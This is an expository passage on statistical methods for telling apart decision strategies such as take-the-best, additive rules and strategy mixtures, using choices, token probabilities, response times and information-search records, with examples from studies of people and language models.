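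Banavar and Bansak used six yes/no attributes. In one condition the options differed on all six, so an additive chooser would match take-the-best if its largest weight exceeded the other five combined, which is true of about 19% of random sets of weights. In the other condition the options matched on some attributes, so an additive chooser would always match take-the-best only if each weight exceeded all the smaller ones combined, which is true of about 2% of random sets. This difference could partly explain why they classified fewer people as using take-the-best in the second condition. They consider this unlikely because if additive choosers had been classified as take-the-best in the first condition and as additive in the second, response times should have changed in both groups, but they changed only in the take-the-best group.

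### Fitting a regression to take-the-best

A regression fitted to take-the-best choices produces the same steep weights. Suppose each option has each yes/no attribute with a probability of one half, and a researcher fits a linear regression to the choices, coded as 1 for A and −1 for B. Attribute 1 determines the choice whenever the options differ on it. Attribute 2 can determine the choice only when the options match on attribute 1, which happens half the time, and is otherwise unrelated to the choice. Its weight is therefore half that of attribute 1, and each later attribute has half the weight of the one before it.

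As the amount of data grows, the four attribute weights converge to the ratio 8:4:2:1. If each attribute has three equally likely levels, the options match on an attribute a third of the time, and the ratio is 27:9:3:1. A constant execution error ε multiplies every weight by 1 − 2ε, so the ratios don't change. An additive rule with these weights always predicts the same choice as error-free take-the-best.

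Logistic regression gives similar but not identical ratios. It also predicts how often the chooser errs on each item, and these predictions fit take-the-best poorly. The table shows a chooser who follows take-the-best with two attributes and a constant 10% error rate. The four types of item are equally common, and the best-fitting weights are about 2.47 and 1.03.

| Attribute 1 favors | Attribute 2 favors | True share choosing A | Share predicted by regression |
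|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 90% | 97% |
| A | neither | 90% | 92% |
| A | B | 90% | 81% |
| neither | A | 90% | 74% |

The regression predicts the more common answer every time but gets each answer's share wrong. With 30 independent answers of each type, a G² test would reject the regression roughly 80% of the time. A researcher who reported only the percentage of correct predictions would miss the error.

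### What the errors can reveal

The two strategies are easiest to tell apart if the additive chooser makes fewer errors when one option has a larger lead. The next table uses the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, so both strategies would make the same choices if they made no errors. It compares an additive chooser, whose log-odds of choosing an option are half that option's weighted lead, with two versions of take-the-best. One version has a constant error rate of 10%. The other's error rate rises by five percentage points with each attribute it has to check, similar to a version that Heck and colleagues tested on people.

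| Attributes of A | Attributes of B | Additive | Take-the-best, constant error | Take-the-best, rising error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 98% | 90% | 95% |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 62% | 90% | 95% |
| 4 | none | 62% | 90% | 80% |

The first two rows provide the best test. Take-the-best decides both items on attribute 1, so the lesser attributes should make no difference, whether the error rate is constant or depends on how far the chooser searched. The third row is less useful because an additive chooser and a take-the-best chooser whose errors rise with longer searches both become less reliable there.

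Token probabilities make this test more sensitive. Suppose a language model is ten times as decisive as the additive chooser in the table. Its log-odds are then 40 on the first item and 5 on the second, so it picks A more than 99% of the time on both. Forty sampled answers would probably look the same for the two items, but the log-odds would still differ by 35. Log-odds also vary with product names and wording, even if the model ignores the lesser attributes, so the researcher has to compare the gap between item types with that variation.

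However, the test examines a strategy together with an assumption about its errors. A chooser that adds up all the attributes and errs 10% of the time would pick A 90% of the time in every row, just as take-the-best with a constant error rate would. Conversely, a model might choose by attribute 1 but become less confident when the other attributes disagree, which would make its answers look additive. A chooser that occasionally switches strategies can also look as if it is making trade-offs.

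Davis-Stober and Brown cite the economist John Hey's warning that researchers "should not be silent about noise", because different assumptions about errors can change which strategy fits best. They score each strategy under several error rules and report the best combination of strategy and error rule. This helps only if the combinations predict different answer probabilities.

Bergert and Nosofsky (2007) showed that generalized versions of the two strategies can predict exactly the same probabilities. Their generalized take-the-best searches the attributes in a random order, in which attributes with larger weights tend to come first. If W_A is the total weight of the attributes that favor A, and W_B the total for B, the first attribute to distinguish the options favors A with probability

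P(A) = W_A / (W_A + W_B)

An additive chooser that totals the evidence for each option and chooses in proportion to the totals follows the same formula, so even exact token probabilities could not distinguish the two strategies. For example, when attribute 1 favors one option and the other three favor the other, both strategies would choose A about 45% of the time with the original log-odds weights.

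Bergert and Nosofsky used response times, which fitted the single-attribute version better for most of their participants. Glöckner extended Bröder and Schiffer's method to measures other than choices in *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically*, because choices alone cannot separate theories that differ only in the underlying process. A language model's activations are another possible source of evidence.

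### One process or several strategies?

Two strategies that can make the same choices may also be two settings of one process. Lee and Cummins (2004), in *Evidence accumulation in decision making*, proposed that a chooser goes through the attributes one at a time, adds up the evidence, and stops once there is enough. If any evidence is enough, the process is take-the-best. If the chooser stops only after using all the information, the process is what they call the rational model, which corresponds here to the weighted additive rule.

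Suppose only A has attribute 1 and only B has the other three. After attribute 1, the running total favors A by 2.20. A chooser with a threshold of 1 stops there and picks A. A chooser with a threshold of 3 continues through the other attributes, and the total falls to 0.81, −0.04 and then −0.44, so it picks B. But we can learn little about the threshold from the choices, because with these weights every threshold up to 2.20 gives the same answers as take-the-best on all 40 items, and every higher threshold gives the same answers as the weighted additive rule.

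In Lee and Cummins' experiment, people learned from feedback to make judgments about real-world items, then judged further cases in which the two models disagreed. Each person followed one model quite consistently, but people differed widely in which one. The unified model could describe these differences, and it scored better on minimum description length despite its extra flexibility.

Supporters of multiple strategies can accept this result and still say that people have a toolbox of distinct rules, and that consistent individuals are using different tools. They can add that a named strategy makes a riskier prediction than a threshold that can take any value. Supporters of a unified process reply that a criterion such as minimum description length penalizes the threshold's flexibility. They also point out that toolbox supporters can always add another rule, and must explain how people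 choose which rule to use.

The two views differ most clearly at intermediate thresholds. Suppose there are five attributes, each with a validity of about .8 and so a weight of about 1.39, and the threshold is 2. If A has attributes 1 and 2 and B has the other three, the chooser stops after two attributes and picks A. If A has only attribute 1 and B has attributes 2, 3 and 4, the evidence for B reaches the threshold and the chooser picks B. Take-the-best picks A both times, and adding up all the attributes gives B both times. Unequal weights could also produce A and then B, so the researcher first has to check that the chooser treats the attributes as nearly equal.

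Other unified accounts vary something other than the threshold. Bhatia's *Choice Rules and Accumulator Networks* describes a single network that can implement lexicographic choice, tallying and equal weighting. Jagadish and colleagues' automated system proposed a theory in which people differ in the power to which they raise the validities. With validities of .9, .8, .7 and .6, any power above about 4.9 gives exactly the same choices as take-the-best, so error-free choices cannot distinguish a power of 5 from a power of 50.

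Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, approach the question through learning. They start from ridge regression, which chooses weights w to minimize

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

The first term measures the prediction error on the training examples, and the second penalizes large weights. In Bayesian terms, θ is the strength of a prior belief that the weights are close to zero. At θ = 0, the method is ordinary regression. If the learner knows whether higher or lower values of each attribute are better, strengthening the prior shrinks all the weights toward zero while their ratios approach 1. Choices between two options depend only on these ratios, so in the limit the learner tallies.

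Take-the-best needs a different construction. The learner makes a separate prediction for each attribute, and the prior suppresses any influence from the other attributes. In the limit, each attribute's weight depends only on its own validity v and equals 2v − 1, up to scaling. This is twice the corrected weight that Jekel and colleagues recommend. The learner then follows the strongest single prediction, as take-the-best does. The prior produces the weights, but the theorist has to choose this decision rule. If each prediction gets one vote instead, the same weights lead to tallying.

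Parpart and colleagues found that both heuristics performed worse than models with priors of intermediate strength on all 20 real-world datasets they tested. They suggest that heuristics may fit people's behavior only because they closely mimic a more sophisticated strategy. Researchers can test for similar mimicry in a language model that learns from examples in its prompt by adding more examples. The examples won't affect the model's choices if it tallies with the direction of each attribute fixed in advance. A model that learns with a strong but finite prior would look like it was tallying at first, but would gradually give the attributes unequal weights.

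Banavar and Bansak ask how a rule whose lesser attributes never change the outcome really differs from a rule that never consults them. One answer is that the two rules can choose differently once the options change. Suppose a model uses the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, and a researcher who has tested it only on yes/no attributes labels it as take-the-best. If attribute 2 gains a third level, a two-level lead on it is worth 8, the same as attribute 1, so any further advantage will outweigh attribute 1. If attribute 1 is safety, a user who put safety first would then see the model override that priority, although it had never done so in testing. If no possible item separates two rules, they differ only in how the chooser reaches its answer.

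### Missing candidates

Moshagen and Hilbig's simulations showed that the best candidate strategy is still selected when all the candidates are bad. Their test of fit can reveal that something is missing from the set, but it can't identify what.

Jagadish and colleagues ran an automated system on human volunteers, and *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* ran it on Centaur. The results show how much better a theory that is not on the list of candidates can predict choices. The system's search started from take-the-best and the weighted additive rule when the options had yes/no ratings, and from take-the-best and tallying when they had numerical ratings. The table shows how well six theories predicted people's choices in the same ten experiments with numerical ratings. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares of people who chose option B.

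| Theory | Origin | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Tallying | starting theory | .161 |
| Take-the-best | starting theory | .110 |
| Adding relative differences | found using Centaur | .034 |
| Ordered search with adding as a fallback | found using Centaur | .021 |
| Weighted adding with diminishing returns | found using people | .018 |
| Weighted adding of passes and fails | found using people | .018 |

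A researcher who compared only the starting theories would have chosen take-the-best, whose predictions were typically off by about 33 percentage points. The best theories were off by about 13 points, though they had an advantage because the search had used the same ten experiments. The two theories found using Centaur, however, were developed without those experiments.

The search also produced new pairs of theories that are hard to tell apart. In the diminishing-returns theory, a rise in a rating from 0 to 1 counts for more than a rise from 4 to 5. In the threshold theory, the chooser adds up the weights of the ratings that pass a threshold. Jagadish and colleagues preferred the diminishing-returns theory because it predicted a nearly even split on 20% of the pairs of options, compared with 54% for the threshold theory.

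They then tested preregistered predictions of the diminishing-returns theory on new participants. On items designed to separate it from an older strategy, the theory matched people's choices more often than that strategy did, by 26 percentage points for the weighted additive rule, 36 for tallying and 27 for take-the-best. When one option had an advantage among low ratings and the other had an equal advantage among high ratings, people chose the first option 58% of the time.

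Evidence for a third prediction was weaker. Raising all the ratings by the same amount reduced the average share choosing the target option only from 77.4% to 74.5%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. The three planned comparisons between models also left out the pass-or-fail theory, which had fitted equally well.

The run on Centaur ended with a similar pair of theories. One is the ordered search. The other uses every attribute but shrinks each difference relative to the largest one between the options, so a single big advantage can outweigh several small ones. The two theories describe quite different processes, yet both predicted people's choices far better than the starting theories. Centaur's own quirks could have shaped either theory, and *Sparks* notes that the system's procedure for comparing theories cannot detect this influence. The influence is a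 problem for research on people, but not for research on how Centaur itself chooses.

Jagadish and colleagues' tests with simulated choosers show that a theory can predict choices well without fully capturing the mechanism behind them. When the choosers made no errors, the better of the two final theories predicted their choices almost as well as the true strategy did. But when a language model rated how closely the final theories' mechanisms resembled the true one, the average score was only .70 out of 1. The average fell to .53 when random answers replaced three quarters of the choices.

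The system searches only the experiments and types of model the researcher allows, and the language models inside it favor mechanisms common in their training data. It checks that each theory's code runs and predicts the choices, but not that the code matches the theory's verbal description. Someone who uses such a search to classify a language model's strategy therefore needs to read the winning theory's code before naming the strategy.

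## Telling a mixture of strategies from one noisy strategy

Most of the methods so far assume that a chooser follows one strategy and sometimes makes errors. But a chooser may use different strategies on different occasions. Davis-Stober and Brown give the example of someone who orders the cheapest meal on some days and the best food on others. A researcher who expects this person to choose by price would mistake the orders for the best food for errors.

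A mixture of strategies and one noisy strategy lead to different future choices. A shopper who follows one strategy but makes a mistake 20% of the time will sometimes buy a product that is both more expensive and worse, while a shopper who switches between choosing by price and choosing by quality never will.

Suppose a chooser bases each choice on one randomly drawn attribute and picks the option that is better on that attribute. It draws attribute 1 with probability .5, attribute 2 with probability .3 and attribute 3 with probability .2. If option A is better on attributes 1 and 3 and option B is better on attribute 2, the chooser picks A 70% of the time.

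Now suppose another chooser adds up all three attributes with some noise, so that its log-odds of choosing A are the weights of the attributes favoring A minus the weights of those favoring B. It will have the same choice rates on every item that involves a trade-off if

w₁ − w₂ − w₃ = ln(.5/.5) = 0
w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = ln(.7/.3) ≈ 0.85
w₁ + w₂ − w₃ = ln(.8/.2) ≈ 1.39

The solution is w₁ ≈ 1.12, w₂ ≈ 0.69 and w₃ ≈ 0.42. The exact match is not evidence for the additive rule, because three adjustable weights can reproduce any three rates between 0 and 1. The two choosers differ only on items without a trade-off, which are in the last two rows of the table.

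| A is better on | B is better on | Mixture picks A | Additive rule picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | .50 | .50 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | .70 | .70 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | .80 | .80 |
| 1, 2, 3 | none | 1.00 | .90 |
| 3 (equal on 1 and 2) | none | 1.00 | .60 |

When A is better on every attribute, the mixture picks A whichever attribute it draws. An additive chooser would pick A 30 times in a row only about 5% of the time. The last item gives the same level of evidence in six answers, but only if the mixture draws again when the options match on the attribute it drew. If it guesses instead, it picks A 60% of the time, as the additive chooser does.

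A chooser that switches strategies can slip as well. With a 10% error rate, the mixture picks A on 50%, 66% and 74% of the trade-off items, and on 90% of the items where A is better on everything. A rate of 90% on those items is therefore not enough to identify the additive rule. The researcher has to compare it with the trade-off items. Let p₁₂ be the rate at which the chooser picks an option that is better on attributes 1 and 2 but worse on attribute 3, and define the other rates in the same way. The mixture predicts

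p₁₂₃ = p₁₂ + p₁₃ − p₁

whatever its error rate, as long as that rate is constant. Here this gives .74 + .66 − .50 = .90. The additive rule predicts the same relation between the log-odds instead of the probabilities, which gives .85.

This test works only if the additive chooser's noise is logistic. An additive chooser that picks each option in proportion to the total weight in its favor has the same choice rates as the mixture, as Bergert and Nosofsky showed. Changing the size of the attribute differences can help tell these two apart. Doubling A's lead on attribute 1 in the first item raises the logistic chooser's rate of picking A from 50% to 75%, and the proportional chooser also picks A more often. The mixture stays at 50% if it checks only which option is better on each attribute.

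### Repeated prompts and repeated choices

Repeating one prompt many times would not reveal a mixture. Suppose a researcher sends the second item in the table 1,000 times, each time in a new conversation. The mixture picks A whenever it draws attribute 1 or 3, so each answer is A with probability .7, independently of the others. The same is true of the additive chooser. In both cases the number of A answers has a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of about 14, and more samples would only make the estimate of .7 more precise.

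When a language model answers with a single letter, the only random step is sampling that letter, so the model does not choose a strategy at random first. It can still use different strategies for different prompts. A model that writes out its reasoning can also use different strategies for the same prompt, because its reasoning may differ between runs.

A researcher can test whether the strategy depends on the prompt by sampling many items several times each. Suppose a model decides by price on 70% of items and by reviews on the rest, and always answers a given item the same way. If price always favors A and reviews always favor B, the model picks A 70% of the time overall, but two answers to the same item always agree. If every item has a 70% chance of producing A, two answers to the same item agree only 58% of the time. High agreement doesn't prove that the model switches strategies, though,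 since an additive rule whose weights depend on the item could also produce it.

Asking for several choices in one conversation can reveal a mixture if the model uses the same strategy from one choice to the next. The next table assumes a researcher asks about the first three items of the earlier table in order.

| Answers | One attribute used throughout | Independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 50% | 28% |
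| B, B, A | 30% | 12% |
| B, A, B | 20% | 7% |
| Any other pattern | 0% | 53% |

Both columns have the same rate for each item, so only the patterns can distinguish them. If the answers were independent, five conversations would all show one of the first three patterns only about 2% of the time.

Answers within a conversation can be related for other reasons. The model's earlier answers are part of its input, and it may repeat the last letter. Varying which option has which label guards against this. The researcher can also write the earlier answers instead of having the model produce them. If written answers that favor the cheaper product make the model choose by price afterward, the text of the conversation is enough to sustain a strategy.

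Feedback can change the mixture during a session. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, describes a theory in which people learn which strategies pay off. The probability of using strategy i is

pᵢ = qᵢ / Σⱼ qⱼ

where qᵢ is how much the person expects from the strategy. After each choice, the person adds the payoff to the q of the strategy they used. Rieskamp fitted the theory to an experiment in which 24 people chose between company shares and had to pay for each cue. On average, they began with a 41% probability of using take-the-best and a 59% probability of using the weighted additive rule. The starting values of q added up to 18 times the payoff for a correct answer, so one success with take-the-best, ignoring the cost of cues, would raise its probability to about 44%. The theory also includes an execution error, which averaged 18%. Rieskamp warns that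 "selecting a strategy" is only an interpretation of how well the strategy predicts behavior, and that a theory without any strategies might predict it better.

### The single-probabilistic-attribute model

*Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* tests whether people who seem to weigh all the attributes are instead using a mixture like the one above. In its single-probabilistic-attribute (SPA) model, the chooser draws one attribute for each decision, with probability proportional to the attribute's weight, and picks the option that scores higher on it.

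The researchers simulated choices between job candidates with ratings from 1 to 9 on three attributes, whose weights were 3, 2 and 1. A regression on SPA's choices recovered nearly the same relative weights as a regression on the choices of a noisy weighted additive rule. But SPA chose the candidate with the higher weighted sum only 73% of the time with three attributes, 69% with four and 67% with five. A chooser well above these rates cannot be using SPA, but it could be using a noisy additive rule, which can reach any rate depending on its noise.

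The researchers then added a threshold. If the candidates' ratings on the drawn attribute are too close, the chooser draws another attribute. With a threshold of three points and three attributes, SPA picked the better candidate 83% of the time, about as often as people do. The researchers classified these simulated choosers by counting matches, as they did with people, and labeled 85% of them weighted additive, although each choice depended on a single attribute.

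Likelihood methods did better, but their errors were mostly in the same direction. They correctly identified 80% of 50 data sets simulated from SPA with a threshold and attributed 16% to the weighted additive rule. They correctly identified 98% of the data sets from the weighted additive rule. They are therefore more likely to misclassify a mixture as an additive rule than the reverse.

In the first experiment, 54 people made 150 choices for each number of attributes. With three attributes, 37 of them appeared to use a weighted additive strategy. Sixteen of these chose the better candidate too often for SPA to explain their choices with any threshold, but the choices of the other 21 were compatible with both SPA and a weighted additive strategy.

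The researchers used response times to decide between them. Suppose that in one pair, candidate A leads by six points on the most important attribute but trails by six on the next and four on the last. In another pair, A leads by two points on the most important attribute, trails by two on the next and ties on the last. A's weighted average is a third of a point higher in both pairs, so an additive chooser should find the two choices equally hard. Someone who looks at one attribute should decide faster in the first pair, because the difference on every attribute is large.

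In simulations, the correlation between response time and the spread of the differences was −.18 for SPA and .01 for the additive rule. Among the 21 people it averaged .05, and the Bayes factors favored no correlation by an average of 8.5. People were less confident when the differences were more spread out, but they should have been more confident if they were using SPA. A second experiment with 63 people again found no negative correlation with response time. The evidence therefore favors the view that people whose choices look weighted additive on this task add up the attributes rather than switch between them.

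Bergert and Nosofsky had reached the opposite conclusion. Their participants learned from feedback which features of pictured insects indicated poison, and during training, using the best single feature always led to the same answer as adding up all the features. The job candidates, by contrast, came with numerical ratings and stated weights. How people learn the weights may therefore affect which process they use, and the same could be true of language models that learn from examples in a prompt.

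The limit on how often SPA can pick the better option also applies to language models. The limit depends on the items, so a researcher has to simulate it for each new test.

### Classifying mixtures

Davis-Stober and Brown add mixtures to the list of candidate strategies. They write each strategy as a list of predictions, with 1 for A, 0 for B and .5 for a guess. A mixture predicts the average of these lists, weighted by each strategy's share. A mixture has no execution error, so switching between strategies has to explain all the variation in the answers.

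In one of their examples, take-the-best, tallying and the weighted additive rule make the same predictions as on the two items used earlier. Only take-the-best produces A on item 1, while both take-the-best and the weighted additive rule produce A on item 2. A mixture of the three strategies can therefore produce any rates of A, provided A is not more common on item 1 than on item 2.

The language model in the earlier example chose A on 14 of 20 trials for item 1 and 17 of 20 for item 2. A mixture that uses take-the-best 70% of the time and each of the other two strategies 15% of the time reproduces these rates exactly. Its likelihood is 1.9 times that of take-the-best with a constant error rate. But the mixture can fit many more records, and after a penalty for this flexibility, take-the-best is favored by a factor of 3.3 with BIC and 2.6 with normalized maximum likelihood. Neither factor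 is large, so it remains unclear whether the language model mixes strategies or uses take-the-best with errors.

Take-the-best and tallying always disagree on these two items. A model that uses take-the-best 77.5% of the time and tallying 22.5% of the time would therefore give each answer as often as a model that always uses take-the-best but errs 22.5% of the time. Researchers could not tell these explanations apart however many answers to these items they collected. They need an item on which the strategies agree, such as one where A has every attribute. The mixture would always pick A, while noisy take-the-best would pick it 77.5% of the time.

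The same problem appeared in Davis-Stober and Brown's simulations. For three of the 25 simulated choosers, BIC gave identical scores to a single strategy with errors and a mixture of two strategies. Normalized maximum likelihood favored the single-strategy model because that model can fit fewer records. Preferring the simpler explanation is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that these choosers never switched strategies.

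Davis-Stober and Brown also applied the method to an experiment by Tversky on gambles that ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Eight people saw each of the ten pairs of gambles 20 times. A lexicographic semiorder with errors best explained the choices of two people, and a mixture of choosing by probability and choosing by payoff best explained those of the other six.

However, the gamble with the better chance of winning always had the lower payoff, so choosing by probability and choosing by payoff led to opposite choices on every pair. Someone who chose by payoff 30% of the time and by probability otherwise would have the same choice rates as someone who always chose by probability but made errors 30% of the time. Davis-Stober and Brown limited the error rate to 20%, which ruled out the second description. The evidence that these six people switched strategies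 therefore depends on that limit. A few pairs in which one gamble had both the better chance and the higher payoff would have been a direct test.

The method also assumes that answers are independent, so it ignores their order. Someone who chose by probability for the first half of the session and by payoff for the second would get the same score as someone who switched at random.

### Evidence from language models

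In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that language models switch strategies. They asked ten models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the length of each river. The models' comparisons often contradicted their own numbers, although following the numbers would have given more correct answers.

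Lehmann and colleagues suspected that the models were using superficial cues: which river the question mentioned first, which was more popular, and which name was more closely associated with words like "longest". Such cues often point to the right answer, since famous mountains tend to be high. They therefore selected questions so that all 16 combinations of right and wrong appeared equally often, which made each cue, and the ranking implied by the model's own numbers, right half the time and independent of the rest.

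On these questions, option order had the largest effect of the three superficial cues in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be correct when the right answer was in its preferred position. Popularity made a correct answer about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely. Having the right numbers mattered more in larger models, where it made a correct answer about 1.5 times as likely.

Lehmann and colleagues then trained a logistic regression to predict each model's answers from the superficial cues alone. This let them sort the answers into four cases.

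| The answer matches | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Only the model's numbers | numerical knowledge |
| Only the cue-based prediction | superficial cues |
| Both | either one |
| Neither | unexplained |

Few answers matched neither the cues nor the model's numbers. The smallest models' answers matched only the cues more often than only the numbers, while the reverse was true of the largest models. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the gap between the model's two numbers was about 0.8 standard deviations larger when the answer matched only the numbers than when it matched only the cues, but in the 1-billion-parameter models this difference was close to zero. When answers matched only the cues, the model's numbers tended to be less accurate and to vary more between wordings, especially in larger models. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at choosing when to rely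 on their numbers.

A single additive rule could produce the same pattern. If a model always adds the gap between its numbers to the superficial cues, a large gap will outweigh the cues and a small one will not, so the model will seem to switch between numbers and cues. A small model might give the gap very little weight. Unstable numbers could also create apparent switching, because the lengths a model uses in the comparison may differ from the ones it states when asked.

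Token probabilities could help distinguish these explanations. If a model adds everything up, being mentioned first should change the log-odds by the same amount whether the gap is large or small. If it relies on its numbers when the gap is large, this effect should be smaller for large gaps. Risk ratios and counts of the four cases cannot show this difference.

*Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) examines whether players change strategy depending on their partner. In its card game, two players hold cards numbered from 1 to 100 and must play them in ascending order without communicating. The only clue to a partner's cards is how long the partner waits. The players were 150 people, ten language models given text prompts, and three computer-use agents, which are models that operate a program through its screen.

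Each played with programmed partners. A linear partner waited half a second for every number between the last card played and its own lowest card. A Bayesian partner treated the other player's silence as evidence that they held high cards, and played once it calculated an 85% chance that its own card was lower. Some versions of these partners also adjusted to the other player's speed, and one partner played at random.

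For each game, Yang and colleagues fitted six strategies to the player's timing and selected the best with a criterion similar to BIC. Using BIC instead gave the same strategy in 80.3% of games. People's best-fitting strategy depended on the partner. A constant waiting time fitted best with random partners and with linear partners that did not adjust their speed, and a Bayesian strategy fitted best with the others. Most models had the same best-fitting strategy with every kind of partner, usually Bayesian for larger models and random for smaller ones.

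These results suggest the models did not switch strategies between partners, but they provide little evidence about switching within a game. Each game received a single label, so a player who started with one strategy and ended with another would be classified by whichever fitted the whole game better. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that players may mix strategies or change them over time. Each person also played with only one kind of partner, so the study shows that groups with different partners behaved differently, but it did not observe anyone switching.

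Comparing labels between settings can also exaggerate switching. In the two conditions of Banavar and Bansak's experiment, 67% and 76% of people did not keep the same label across all three political domains. But a classifier that is right 80% of the time, independently in each setting, would give more than one label across three settings to about half of the people who never switched.

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, studied choices within a session. Two older models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, chose between options A and B 100 times and saw both payoffs after each choice. The researchers compared the choices with three rules: pick whichever option paid more in the last round, pick whichever has paid more on average, or stay with an option until it fails to pay a positive amount (win-stay, lose-shift). No model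 followed one rule consistently in all four tasks.

The table shows the percentage of choices that matched selected rules. Each prompt to Gemini included a summary of all previous rounds, while GPT-4o mini received those rounds as an ordinary conversation.

| Payoffs | Gemini: last round | Gemini: average | GPT-4o mini: last round | GPT-4o mini: win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0. B: usually 1, sometimes −10 | 81 | 56 | 91 | 91 |
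| A: 0. B: usually −1, sometimes 10 | 93 | 52 | 56 | 92 |
| A: 6 and B: 8, or both 0 | 75 | 96 | 63 | 69 |
| A: 6 and B: 0, or A: 0 and B: 9 | 88 | 63 | 100 | 100 |

A single rule that skips tied rounds could explain why Gemini seems to switch from following the last round to following the average in the third task. Both options paid 0 in about half the rounds of that task, so the last round often gave no reason to prefer either. A chooser that went by the most recent round in which the payoffs differed would almost always pick B. Its choices would match the average rule nearly every time, and the last-round rule about 75% of the time if that rule guesses after a tie. Both rates are close to Gemini's actual rates.

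For GPT-4o mini, win-stay, lose-shift matched at least as many choices as either of the other rules in all four tasks. In the second task, the rule predicts alternating between A and B in most rounds, because neither 0 nor −1 is a positive payoff. GPT-4o mini chose B 49% of the time, which fits this pattern. It could therefore have been following this one rule with errors, but the rule matched only 69% of its choices in the third task, so it could also have used another strategy in many rounds. The order of the mismatches would help distinguish these explanations, because errors should be scattered through the session, while a temporary change of strategy should produce several mismatches in a row.

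## Information search and response effort as evidence

Two strategies that lead to the same choice may need different information and different amounts of work. Take-the-best can stop after one attribute, while tallying normally needs them all. Researchers who study people therefore also record what a person looks up before choosing and how long the choice takes. A language model provides neither record by default. It receives the whole prompt at once, and a one-letter answer takes the same amount of computation for easy and hard items of the same length.

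### Information boards and Mouselab

In the 1970s, researchers put cards with attribute values in envelopes on a board. To learn an apartment's rent, for example, a participant had to open the envelope that held it, and the researcher recorded the order in which the participant opened the envelopes. Mouselab, a computer program from the 1980s, hides the values in boxes on a screen and reveals each one when the participant moves the mouse to it. According to MouselabWEB's *Research Applications*, researchers have used a web version in experiments since 2004.

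Suppose a shopper compares two pairs of headphones on such a screen and opens five of the six boxes in this order: price of the first pair, price of the second, reviews of the first, reviews of the second, battery life of the second. Researchers usually calculate three measures from a sequence like this.

The shopper opened five of the six cells, or 83%. The spread across attributes measures how evenly the shopper divided those openings. Price and reviews each got 40% of the openings and battery life got 20%, so the standard deviation of the shares is .09. It would be 0 for an even search and .47 for a shopper who looked only at prices.

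Payne's search index, named after the psychologist John Payne, describes the order of the search:

index = (option-wise − attribute-wise) / (option-wise + attribute-wise)

A transition is option-wise if it moves to another attribute of the same option, and attribute-wise if it moves to the same attribute of another option. The moves from the first price to the second and from the first review score to the second are attribute-wise. The last move, from the reviews of the second pair to its battery life, is option-wise. The move from the second price to the first review score changes both the option and the attribute, so it does not count. The index is therefore (1 − 2)/(1 + 2) = −.33, on a scale from −1 for a purely attribute-wise search to 1 for a purely option-wise one.

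The index is unreliable when there are only two options. A shopper who opens all six boxes attribute by attribute, always starting with the first option, gets an index of −1. A shopper who starts each new attribute with the option just viewed also compares attribute by attribute, but gets −.2 because each step to a new attribute now counts as option-wise. Opening the boxes in random order produces, on average, two option-wise transitions for every attribute-wise one, which corresponds to an index of .33. Researchers therefore need to compare the index with what random search would produce on a table of the same size.

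### What each strategy predicts

| Strategy | Share of cells opened | Spread across attributes | Search index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | small, unless the top attributes tie | uneven | negative |
| Elimination by aspects | smaller as options drop out | uneven | negative |
| Satisficing | depends on when an acceptable option appears | fairly even | positive |
| Equal weighting, weighted additive rule | all | even | positive |
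| Tallying | all | even | positive or negative |

According to Glöckner, researchers usually take an attribute-wise search that concentrates on the most valid attribute as a sign of take-the-best, and an option-wise search that covers all attributes equally as a sign of equal weighting or another compensatory strategy. Tallying can involve either option-wise or attribute-wise search because a person can count each option's good points separately or compare the options one attribute at a time.

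An additive chooser can sometimes stop early, although the predictions for the compensatory strategies assume that the chooser never does. Suppose attributes 1 and 2 both favor option A, using the log-odds weights from the earlier example (2.20, 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41). Option A then leads by 3.58, and the remaining attributes can reduce that lead by at most 1.25, so an additive chooser can stop after opening only half the cells.

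An additive chooser with the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 can always stop at the first difference. If it did, it would open the same cells as take-the-best, in the same order, and make the same choice. A chooser can also open every cell and then decide by the first attribute on which the options differ. The only firm conclusion from a search record is that a value the chooser neither opened nor already knew did not influence the choice.

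The same search can also precede different choices. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) cites an experiment by Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Kühberger on a well-known problem about a disease outbreak. Describing the outcomes as lives lost instead of lives saved can change what people choose, but in the experiment it did not change which information they looked up.

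Another objection is that hiding the values changes how people decide. Glöckner argues that Mouselab forces people to view the values one at a time, which prevents quick comparisons and overall impressions. People who would normally form an overall impression may switch to a more deliberate strategy. He considers eye tracking less intrusive because all the values stay visible.

Making information harder to get also seems to lead people to use less of it. *Strategy selection in decisions from givens* (Pachur, 2022) cites an experiment by Bröder and Schiffer in which 44% of people appeared to use take-the-best when they had to recall the attribute values from memory, compared with 20% when the values were on the screen. People may therefore use take-the-best more often with a board that hides the values than they would in a shop.

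### Choices, response times and confidence in one likelihood

Glöckner's multiple-measure maximum likelihood method leaves all values visible. It asks how probable a strategy makes a person's choices, response times and confidence ratings together:

L = L(choices) × L(times) × L(confidence)

The likelihood of the choices is the one from Bröder and Schiffer's method. For the response times, the method takes logarithms and assumes that they follow a normal distribution, whose mean depends on the item:

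L(times) = Πᵢ (1/√(2πσ²)) × exp(−(xᵢ − μ − tᵢR)²/(2σ²))

Here xᵢ is the logarithm of the time taken on item i, μ is the person's average, σ is the random variation around the predicted value, and tᵢ is the strategy's prediction for that item. R measures how strongly the person's times follow the prediction. The confidence term has the same form, with its own average, variation and scale.

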